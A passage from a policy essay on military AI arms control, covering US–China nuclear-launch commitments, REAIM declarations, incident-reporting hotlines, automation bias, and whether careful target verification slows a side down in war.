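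### What rivals can agree on

States can agree on limits without trusting each other's AI. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a useful public commitment to a rule both sides had good reasons to follow, but it included no way to verify compliance. The rule also does not protect a leader from bad advice, which seems to have led some of Tao's participants to launch even though the decision was theirs.

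The Senate committee's bill has a similar gap. It would ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. A broader agreement could require that sensors that do not use the same software confirm warnings of a nuclear attack. That would address overreliance more directly, although neither side could easily inspect the other's warning system.

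Wider talks have made limited progress. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Such declarations can spread good practice among signatories, but they can't restrain a race between the United States and China when neither has signed.

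Agreements to report incidents may be easier because they require less. If a naval drone strays towards a rival's ship, a quick call explaining the malfunction may prevent the rival from treating it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, with rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other and regular meetings to discuss problems. It lasted through the tense years of the early 1980s, which shows that rivals can maintain such an arrangement, though not how many accidents it prevented. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

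Notification is of limited use in cases of automation bias, because people who believe a machine's error do not know there is anything to report. The American officers planning to board the Chinese ship would have believed the threat was real until somebody checked the chatbot's claim. A hotline might still have helped if they had used it to ask about the cargo before boarding, although that could have given the crew time to hide or destroy any evidence.

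Governments may also fear that reporting a failure will show an enemy how to cause another one. They could report only what the other side needs to know, such as that a drone is out of control and where it is heading. They could also exchange general testing methods without revealing test results. These steps can make a government less certain that a rival is neglecting safety, though they don't prove that the rival is being careful.

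### Does delay help the less careful side?

The main objection to these remedies is that an enemy may not adopt them. If one side spends a day checking a target and the other spends a minute, the careful side could lose ships, territory or the war. Even ARI, which wants tighter rules, accepts that whichever side can observe, decide and act faster has a structural advantage. An agreement among careful states would do little good if a less careful state then defeated them.

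This objection is persuasive when seconds matter, but much less so for fixed buildings. Semafor reports that people normally review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They can have software compare satellite images if something looks odd. In the example above, an automated check would flag about 6% of the targets for another look. On the first day of the Iran war, that would have meant delaying strikes on about 60 of 1,000 targets and going ahead with the other 940. Some of the 60 might have been urgent, but the strike on a naval building in Minab could probably have waited.

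More targets did not bring a quick victory either. By July, Admiral Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources, as cited by O'Connor. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. This suggests that delaying strikes on doubtful sites by a day or two would have done little harm in so long a war, though the war might have gone worse with fewer early strikes.

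Mistakes can also help an enemy. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that even a lawful strike can divide a coalition or alienate people whose help an army needs. He accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and wants allied governments to decide now which judgments humans should keep making. Gallego adds that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights. These harms are hard to predict, and a government that expects to win within days may ignore them.

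Careful testing can therefore be a military advantage, but not always. If a rival recklessly fields a system that works well enough, it may win before the system's faults matter. Armed forces can reduce that risk by doing more of the checking before a crisis, when they can update databases, train staff on realistic failures and test systems against deception. Jack Shanahan, who once led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder. Rebuilding that profession would take years, so commanders could not do it after a war had started.

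Air-defence crews have the least time to check anything, so they depend most on this earlier work. A working link to headquarters and narrower criteria for recognising a missile would have made the Patriot crew in Kuwait less likely to shoot down the British Tornado, without slowing the crew's response to a real missile.
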